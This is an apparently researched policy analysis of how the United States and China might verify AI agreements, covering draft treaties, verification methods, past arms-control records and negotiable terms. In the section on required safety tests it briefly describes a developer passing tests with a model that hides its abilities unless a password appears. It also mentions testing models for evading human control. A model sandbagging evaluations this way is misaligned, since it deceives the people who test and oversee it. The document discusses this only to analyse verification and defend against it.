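Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would cheat on a treaty. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from anything that slowed the leader down, because China is behind in the most advanced models and in hardware.

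They would rather deny China the inputs to AI: chips, the machines that make them, skilled people and access to cloud computing. They cite estimates that the half-life of the West's advantage in these inputs is five to ten years. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the part of the essay containing that figure, so it needs a better source. They also recall Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, and note that some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

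The argument about delay is a serious objection to a cap. If the United States stopped at an agreed size before China reached it, China could catch up without breaking any rule. The argument is much weaker against the reference agreement, which lets both countries keep building. Even under that agreement, the leading country would give its rival advance notice of its largest training runs and get less interesting notices in return.

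The argument about cheating is less clear. If China were certain to cheat and verification could not catch it, the United States should not sign. Dodge and Hochberg think verification is almost impossible. The same model can do legal work in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, they argue, and computing time, model weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". That is a good objection to rules about how people use models, but a weaker one to limits on computing time, which depends on chips that governments can count. Their own policy depends on tracking those chips well enough to keep them out of China. If the United States could do that, it would already have part of what it needs to check an agreement.

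ChinaFile adds that critics expect Beijing to use the talks for show and to complain about export controls. Chinese officials could likewise doubt American sincerity, since the United States tightened those controls days before the Shenzhen summit. Neither suspicion shows that the other side would reject a reciprocal agreement, but each gives domestic opponents an argument against one.

Zhao (2022), in *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification*, uses public sources to examine China's mixed record on verification. In the test-ban negotiations, China resisted letting other countries use intelligence from spies to justify an inspection. It also wanted inspections to require a vote, and the final treaty requires approval from 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. These positions suggest that China might prefer technical evidence from shared equipment to accusations based on American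 intelligence.

### Companies, the Paris Call and the United Nations

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI, as amodo describes. Their appeal is close to a pure tools-first position because they asked for the ability to slow down without saying when anyone should use it. This makes it easier for people at competing companies to sign.

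The same vagueness limits what it reveals about the companies' intentions. A laboratory can support research on pacing while hoping that no pacing is ever imposed on it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, so even a limited arrangement between two American companies can fail. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has talked about something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which would let governments communicate but not verify anything.

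In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, six countries and ten companies promised on 9 November to support outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it contains little to verify.

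Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Under this approach, countries would make a common commitment first and develop the verification tools afterward. It would also give countries with few chips a voice, which a bilateral agreement would not. But the United States rejects global governance of AI, and a year is very little time to design oversight that rival armies would accept. A framework that met the deadline would probably rely on governments' reports about themselves.

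Some experts would start with even less. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. In September a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). Preparing for that situation serves both countries, whichever is ahead, so it avoids the interest-first objection.

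In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the official dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could compare their national rules without inspecting each other. If they later wanted to rely on each other's rules, they would need evidence that the companies were following them.

### A joint paper on verification

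On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries might verify commitments about advanced AI. Twelve Chinese and Western researchers wrote it, including Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. The forum is a non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

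The paper uses lessons from past cooperation to examine how broad goals can become claims that somebody can check. "Develop AI safely" is too vague to verify, so it would have to be turned into a testable claim such as "This site carried out no undeclared training run above 10²⁶ operations in March." Much of the political argument would take place at this step, because each government could see from a precise claim exactly what it would have to reveal.

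Shih and colleagues then discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Some familiar methods give a rough idea of how the three differ politically:

| Approach | Possible methods | What governments would have to accept | What engineers still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspections, audits, interviews | Outsiders with access to sites and staff | Relatively little |
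| Proof | Cryptographic commitments, tests on sealed data | A short list of approved tests | Make the methods work at full scale between rivals |
| Infrastructure | Chip inventories, power meters, network devices | Equipment or counting at data centres | Build devices that resist tampering |

Whether verification creates willingness to agree or depends on it varies by approach. Oversight mostly depends on political willingness, since inspectors could start work soon if governments wanted them. Proof could increase that willingness by reducing what each side reveals, but only after a good deal of research. Infrastructure is somewhere in between, because satellites can already find large data centres without permission, but installing devices inside them requires consent.

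Chinese scholars' involvement in research on technical proof is encouraging for the tools-first view, because such proof could let China demonstrate compliance without admitting many foreign officials. But their involvement is weak evidence of what the Chinese government or army would accept. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more testing and more contact with public authorities and industry.

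Ideas from such groups do sometimes reach governments. Yuyuan Tantian describes how they pass from unofficial expert talks to policy circles and then to national leaders, and gives the incident channel as an example. The founders of AI Safety Connect, an organisation close to the UN, said they had long worked to get such a channel accepted. They are now discussing with Chinese and American colleagues how laboratories in both countries could report incidents. However, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about intentions, access and verification would make any official talks vulnerable.

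### Does joint research give away know-how?

Shih and colleagues call for research and development that both sides can trust. Building devices together would make it easier for each side to rule out hidden functions. It would also bring engineers from rival countries together and give them a reason to ask detailed questions about chips and data centres.

Bucknall and Siddiqui examine three dangers in technical cooperation between rivals: it could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. They find that research on verification mechanisms may be among the more suitable subjects. The danger still varies a lot from one project to another:

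| Joint project | What a rival could learn | A safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating training size from chips and power | Very little that researchers have not published | Use public data and share the software |
| Building tamper sensors or network devices | Ways to defeat similar equipment elsewhere | Use simple parts that protect no national secrets |
| Testing the security of AI chips | Weaknesses that would help in a cyberattack | Use older chips, or work separately and compare results |
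| Designing tests for dangerous abilities | Which abilities to look for, and how to bring them out | Share the method and keep the hardest questions private |

Security testing could also leave both governments knowing how to cheat. If a joint team found ten ways to fool a sensor and fixed eight, both governments would know the other two. They could agree not to use the sensor until those were fixed, but neither could be sure that the other had reported every weakness it found.

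The benefits of cooperation may also be unequal. Carnegie notes that technical safety research on the most advanced models is more established in the United States than in China, so more know-how would probably flow to China at first. American sceptics would see this as a loss. Sharing the knowledge could still be worthwhile if it made Chinese models less dangerous to everyone, since a method for detecting whether a model evades control does not by itself make the model more capable.

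American export law would limit what the engineers could say to each other. Giving a Chinese national controlled technical information can count as an export and require a licence, even if the conversation takes place in California. Published research is generally exempt, which favours projects that publish their results.

The Joint Verification Experiment shows that careful design can reduce the leakage of secrets. The most accurate American method for measuring an explosion used a cable buried close to the bomb, where it could also have picked up signals about the weapon's design. Working together showed both countries this risk, and the rules they later adopted let the host fit devices that blocked unwanted signals.

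The precedent between the United States and China is less encouraging. In the mid-1990s their nuclear weapons laboratories began technical exchanges on arms control and on protecting nuclear material, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. The next year a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended. Scholars at Stanford criticised much of the committee's evidence, but the programme did not recover. An allegation of spying could end a joint AI project in the same way, even if nothing had leaked. The project would be more likely to survive if it used public models and ordinary chips and published its results as it went along.

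## Which agreement designs are politically feasible?

Governments could agree on anything from a hotline for AI accidents to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking. The table below ranks eight designs roughly by how much monitors would have to see. The entries are judgements. A real agreement would probably combine several designs.

| Design | What monitors must observe | What that exposes | Who must consent | Cost of undetected cheating |
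|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Nothing routinely, since each government reports its own incidents | Whatever it chooses to report | The two governments | Low: a missed warning |
| Shared knowledge of risks | Whether findings are genuine and complete | Research results, and hints of how advanced a laboratory is | Governments and laboratories | Fairly low: false reassurance |
| Pooled project | The project's own staff, chips and models | What each state contributes | Contributing states and the host | Moderate: a partner diverts the results |
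| Declared training runs | The size and timing of large runs, and signs of hidden ones | Sites, chip counts and training schedules | Governments, laboratories, cloud operators and countries hosting large sites | Moderate: a lost warning |
| Cap on training compute | The same, with more certainty | The same, in more detail | The same, plus legislatures that must bind companies | High: the cheat advances while others hold back |
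| Required safety tests | Whether the tested model is the real one and shows its full abilities | Model behaviour, test questions and perhaps training methods | The same, plus the testers' governments | High if the tests guard against a serious danger |
| Limits on automated AI research | What AI systems do inside laboratories | Research methods and priorities | Laboratories, and any army doing its own AI research | High: the cheat's progress could compound |
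| Halt to superintelligence | Nearly all AI chips, their use and the work of researchers | Almost everything above, plus people's careers and contacts | Nearly every country with chips or researchers | Possibly irreversible |

An agreement may restrict a country heavily even if verifying it reveals little. A cap on training compute would restrain a leading country much more than a duty to declare its training runs, but monitors would need nearly the same evidence for both. The main difference is that a missed violation would do more harm under a cap, because the violator's rival would have been limiting its own training.

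Governments can share knowledge of risks without inspecting each other's data centres. The receiving government can often confirm a finding by repeating the experiment, but it has no good way to check that the other side has shared everything. Harack and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, which states have not followed consistently during major emergencies. Offers of safety technology can also arouse suspicion. The United States gave the Soviet Union technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but when it considered sharing similar technology with Pakistan, the Pakistani government feared that Americans could use it to disable Pakistan's weapons.

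Verifying a pooled project mostly requires openness about the project itself, which its members can arrange when they set it up. If they want it to be the only project of its kind, they would also have to check that nobody was running a rival one, which would take as much monitoring as a cap or a halt.

Caps can be blunt or fine-grained. A blunt cap restricts the hardware, for example by allowing fast connections only within small, fixed groups of chips. This makes training a very large model slower and more expensive, by a factor of about a hundred in one analysis that Harack and colleagues cite, and monitors learn almost nothing about what the chips are doing. But it would also slow permitted work that needs many connected chips, and it could not stop a state willing to pay the extra cost. A fine-grained cap would not interfere with permitted work, but the monitoring state's software would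 have to examine the computations. Armies would probably prefer the blunt cap and companies the fine-grained one.

Safety tests have a different weakness. A developer could pass every test with a model that hides its abilities unless a request contains a password. Reading the training algorithm might reveal the trick, but the algorithm may be the developer's most sensitive information. Harack and colleagues suggest that the developer's own government could examine the algorithm and publicly vouch for it, which would make any deception more damaging if it were exposed later. This would keep the algorithm from foreigners, but it would not reassure a rival that suspected the government itself.

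### Conditional limits on automated research

In policy recommendations by Fist and colleagues, the Institute for Progress proposes a way to act on the July 2026 appeal for tools to "pace" automated AI development. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff toward bringing AI to more users or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

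A rule that requires a slowdown only past a set threshold has a political advantage, because nobody has to slow AI development when they sign. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could support the same rule, since those who expect slow progress expect that the threshold will never matter.

Rival states would find the rule very hard to verify. Suppose a laboratory with 200,000 chips promised to move half of them from research to serving customers. The chips would stay where they were and might use just as much power, so neither satellites nor power meters would show whether the laboratory had kept its promise. Monitors would have to see what the chips were running, and they would need that access from the start, because otherwise they could not tell when a laboratory had crossed the threshold.

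The institute does not propose a treaty along these lines. It wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, while extending its lead to gain time and leverage. It also wants any policy to avoid disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, which is difficult without verification.

### How verifiable is each kind of agreement?

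Harack and colleagues group possible agreements into five families. They rated an example or two from each in July 2025, first as if states adopted it immediately and then after five years of serious effort:

| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
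| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and stopping dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

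Agreements to share knowledge or chips are politically limited because the state giving them away must consider the risk of misuse tolerable. Better technology would help only slightly, because that state worries about how the other country will later use what it receives.

The ratings rest on Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumptions that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that an agreement may have to cover secret military work. The "No" for data centres therefore applies to a demanding version of regulation. The reference agreement with a high threshold could probably get useful but incomplete verification sooner, because only large sites could reach the threshold quickly.

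The "Yes" after five years warrants more caution because it assumes that both governments would accept the inspected data centres and neutral testing site described earlier, which is the hardest political step. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

Pooled projects get the best rating. One precedent is the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed industries central to war under shared control, but its members had already decided to reconcile. The United States and China could easily run a joint project on a harmless topic, but building the most powerful AI together would be much harder, even if each could verify the other's contribution.

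Emergency response has the same problems as chip licensing. A rival could misuse a shutdown mechanism in a war, and if several states could each veto it, it might almost never be used. Incident notification avoids both problems, but it gives little reassurance because a government may hide an accident, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

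In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. These limits are far below current practice. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Many of those models are public and nobody can recall them, so the draft also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations.

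To enforce this, the treaty would require every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and member states would not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

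Counting chips alone would not be enough, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, historically by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people train models outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Monitoring the technical staff of the leading AI companies is imaginable, since the draft puts their number at around 5,000, but the wider field is much larger, with some 70,000 people attending the main AI conferences.

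### Where the draft strains the political constraints

The draft treaty would require militaries and intelligence agencies to bring their larger clusters into the system. It allows more automation and less physical access at sensitive sites, but its technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A register of nearly every significant cluster in the world would also work well as a list of military targets. This is partly deliberate, since the draft calls for chips to be concentrated where other states could disable them.

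Developers would have to show inspectors all their code and training data, even for training runs one ten-thousandth the size of those the reference agreement might cover. Inspectors could not take storage devices with them, but they could remember what they had read.

The loss of sovereignty would be greater still. A Chinese official could stop an American company from training a medium-sized model in its own building, and an American official could do the same in China. The research ban might also conflict with American free-speech law. The draft's precedent is a rule that treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. Other members would have less say than the two leading powers, whose Executive Council could amend the treaty without the other members' agreement.

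Leaving the treaty would have severe consequences. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. If it then appeared to be building superintelligence, other states could sabotage or bomb its facilities as a last resort, and treaty members would promise not to retaliate for these attacks.

The draft still has a gap where the United States and China would most need reassurance. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even an approved inspection could come too late, because the host has 24 hours to grant access and, at the chip speed used earlier, 50,000 hidden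 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. The draft relies mainly on its chip inventory, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to prevent such a site from existing.

The draft treaty's commentary acknowledges that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It also says that the political will does not exist, and that a small secret research effort might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

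The draft assumes that existing AI models cannot contribute much to dangerous research, which seemed true in August 2025 but now looks doubtful. The Institute for Progress has since described a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given similar time. If AI systems can do the banned research, watching a few thousand people is no longer enough, and monitors would also have to examine how the permitted models are used. The draft notes that this is harder than checking whether someone is creating a new AI.

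The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. By the logic of Coe and Vaynman's model, a government that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would gain nothing from successful cheating, so deterring it would take little monitoring, but a government that expected to control superintelligence would see an enormous gain from cheating. The draft's severe inspections are meant for the second kind of government, which is also the least likely to sign.

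An appendix sketches a hypothetical, gradual path. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration and research on verification. In the second stage, they would make yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems and give advance notice of large training runs, much as in the reference agreement. Limits would come later. But the draft also warns against delay, because a halt would become harder to verify as chips spread and algorithms improve.

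### What past treaties suggest

In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days studying past treaties using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. Three of the resulting analyses cover the implications for AI.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. Whether a treaty was bilateral or multilateral best predicted who did the inspecting. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In multilateral treaties, they did so under only 53 per cent of mechanisms, and otherwise relied on a body created by the treaty or an existing organisation. Such institutions ran only 21 per cent of all mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections.

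Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. Only bilateral treaties included promises not to interfere with satellites and other national means of monitoring.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores agreements from 0 to 100 on how strict their verification is. The score gives the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and somewhat less to whether inspections are automatic and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover. It gives even less to the independence of the inspectors and the provisions on national monitoring.

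| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues argue that political symmetry better explains the highest scores, because the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

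The Iran deal fits this explanation poorly. It involved several powers, but only Iran's nuclear programme came under the new inspections. Iran accepted them in return for sanctions relief, which suggests that a large enough reward can make up for a lack of symmetry.

These studies were done quickly and draw on a small record. The 61 bilateral mechanisms were not chosen independently, because one treaty can contain many of them and the same two superpowers signed several of the treaties. The patterns may therefore reflect American and Soviet habits more than bilateral agreements in general. The scores also depend on weights the team chose, and they measure what a treaty provides for, which can differ from how much cheating it would catch.

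The record somewhat supports starting AI verification with direct checks between the United States and China. It lends less support to Chennery and colleagues' recommendation that governments begin by overseeing laboratories, because their data concern states inspecting other states. A bilateral AI agreement would also need continuous remote monitoring, which institutions mostly carried out in the past, so negotiators would have to combine features that earlier treaties usually kept separate.

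Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to two further difficulties. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, but AI inspectors might have to revise theirs every 6 to 24 months.

One proposal for a multilateral treaty is a new organisation that would continuously monitor power, chip exports and cloud computing, and automatically send inspectors when something looked wrong. No state would have to accuse another, which matters because states rarely accuse a country with a powerful protector. The drawback is that inspectors would mostly be sent to innocent sites if false alarms were as common as in the earlier example, where only about one alarm in twelve was genuine.

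Wan and colleagues expect that AI agreements could copy the reporting requirements and inspection triggers of past treaties more easily than their deep access. Yet they find that verification works best when it prioritizes deep access and dependable triggers. If both are right, the AI verification that governments will accept most readily is likely to be weak.

### Ways to make terms easier to accept

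Negotiators can adjust many terms besides the basic design. This makes Harack and colleagues cautiously optimistic, because two governments with more terms to trade are more likely to find a combination that suits both. However, each concession weakens the agreement in a specific way.

The simplest option is to limit the agreement to the largest sites, or to training and not the use of finished models. This protects many secrets, but anyone who wants to cheat will know which sites or activities are not covered.

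Covering the newest chips first would let monitors concentrate on the most powerful hardware, some of which already has useful security features. Older chips would make up a shrinking share of the total, but the draft treaty points out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. If the world's stock of advanced AI chips grew from roughly 20 million today to 80 million, and monitors covered all the new ones, 75 per cent would be monitored. A state would still need only one in 400 of the old chips to assemble 50,000, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. This gap would close slowly as old chips wore out.

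Delaying disclosure can help protect military secrets. A state could give its rival cryptographic commitments to a list of sensitive sites and what they contain, then reveal individual entries later or in answer to a specific challenge. The delay could start at a year and shrink as trust grew. The hidden list could contain false entries, but opening a few at random would discourage this. If 10 of 200 entries were false, opening 20 would give the monitoring state about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one.

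A gradual rollout reduces the fear of a sudden shift in power, which Harack and colleagues describe as a recurring obstacle in arms control and in negotiations to end civil wars. Each side might exempt some sites at first and give up the exemptions over time. Inspectors from a trusted third country could also do the early visits, and the rival's inspectors could take over later. But a gradual rollout also leaves more time for cheating, and the draft treaty's commentary warns that bringing data centres under monitoring in stages would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

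Reciprocal steps limit what either side can lose. For example, each country could move 1 per cent of its computing capacity to neutral territory every three months, continuing only if the other did the same. If one stopped, the other would have moved at most 1 per cent more of its capacity. Small steps also reduce the gain from breaking the agreement at any one point, but after two years each country would have moved only 8 per cent.

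Finally, governments can link the agreement to something else, such as looser American controls on chip exports. A large enough reward could interest even a government that would otherwise prefer to race. But the chips would also help Chinese developers catch up, so the offer might make the agreement less attractive to Washington. The Institute for Progress wants tighter chip controls partly because they give the United States leverage, and a bargain would give up some of it. Congress is also moving to restrict chip sales by law, which could leave a president with less to offer. Linked agreements are also fragile, since a trade dispute could end the monitoring.

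### Two versions of the reference agreement

These choices could turn the agreement on declared training runs into something either government would reject or something both might consider:

| Term | Likely to be refused | More acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Sites | Every cluster, including military ones | Clusters of at least 10,000 chips, with up to 5,000 military chips exempt on each side |
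| Declaration | Code, data, purpose, exact size and start date | Size range, site and week of starting |
| Evidence | Reporting functions inside chips and resident foreign inspectors | Jointly built devices outside the chips, commitments to records, and occasional joint visits under managed access |
| Rollout | All chips at once | Newest chips first, the rest within 18 months |
| Reports | Live access for the rival | Weekly totals, or daily ones from the largest sites, with detailed records available for testing after a year |
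| Judgement | A secretariat that declares violations and can lower the threshold | A secretariat that publishes facts, with both governments' consent needed for a new threshold |
| In return | Nothing | A review of some chip controls after two years of compliance |

The first version would give better evidence, but it would unite the opponents. Armies would object to declaring their clusters, and laboratories would object to handing over their methods. China would distrust the reporting functions in American chips, and the US Senate would be unlikely to let a secretariat decide which American companies had to report.

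The second version avoids most of these objections because it provides less information. It doesn't cover training runs below 10²⁶ operations, and this gap grows every year as algorithms improve. If they kept improving threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in two years and would no longer be covered. Lowering the threshold could bring it back under the agreement, but either government could refuse.

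This design would also leave some secret training possible. The 5,000 exempt chips would need 579 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is slow enough to be tolerable. If the armies insisted on exempting 20,000, the time would fall to about 145 days. During the first 18 months, a state could also train secretly on older chips at a declared site with little risk that the new devices would detect it. Because detailed records would stay closed for a year, monitors might discover a false report only after the model was in use.

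The second version would give each side regular notice of the other's largest civilian training runs, with some evidence that the notices were accurate. It would not make either country's AI safer, because monitors would not test models or examine what they were for, and neither government could stop a run that alarmed it. A government that mainly fears a surprise from its rival's leading companies would gain something from the notices, but one that fears a secret military programme would gain much less and would still depend on its spies.
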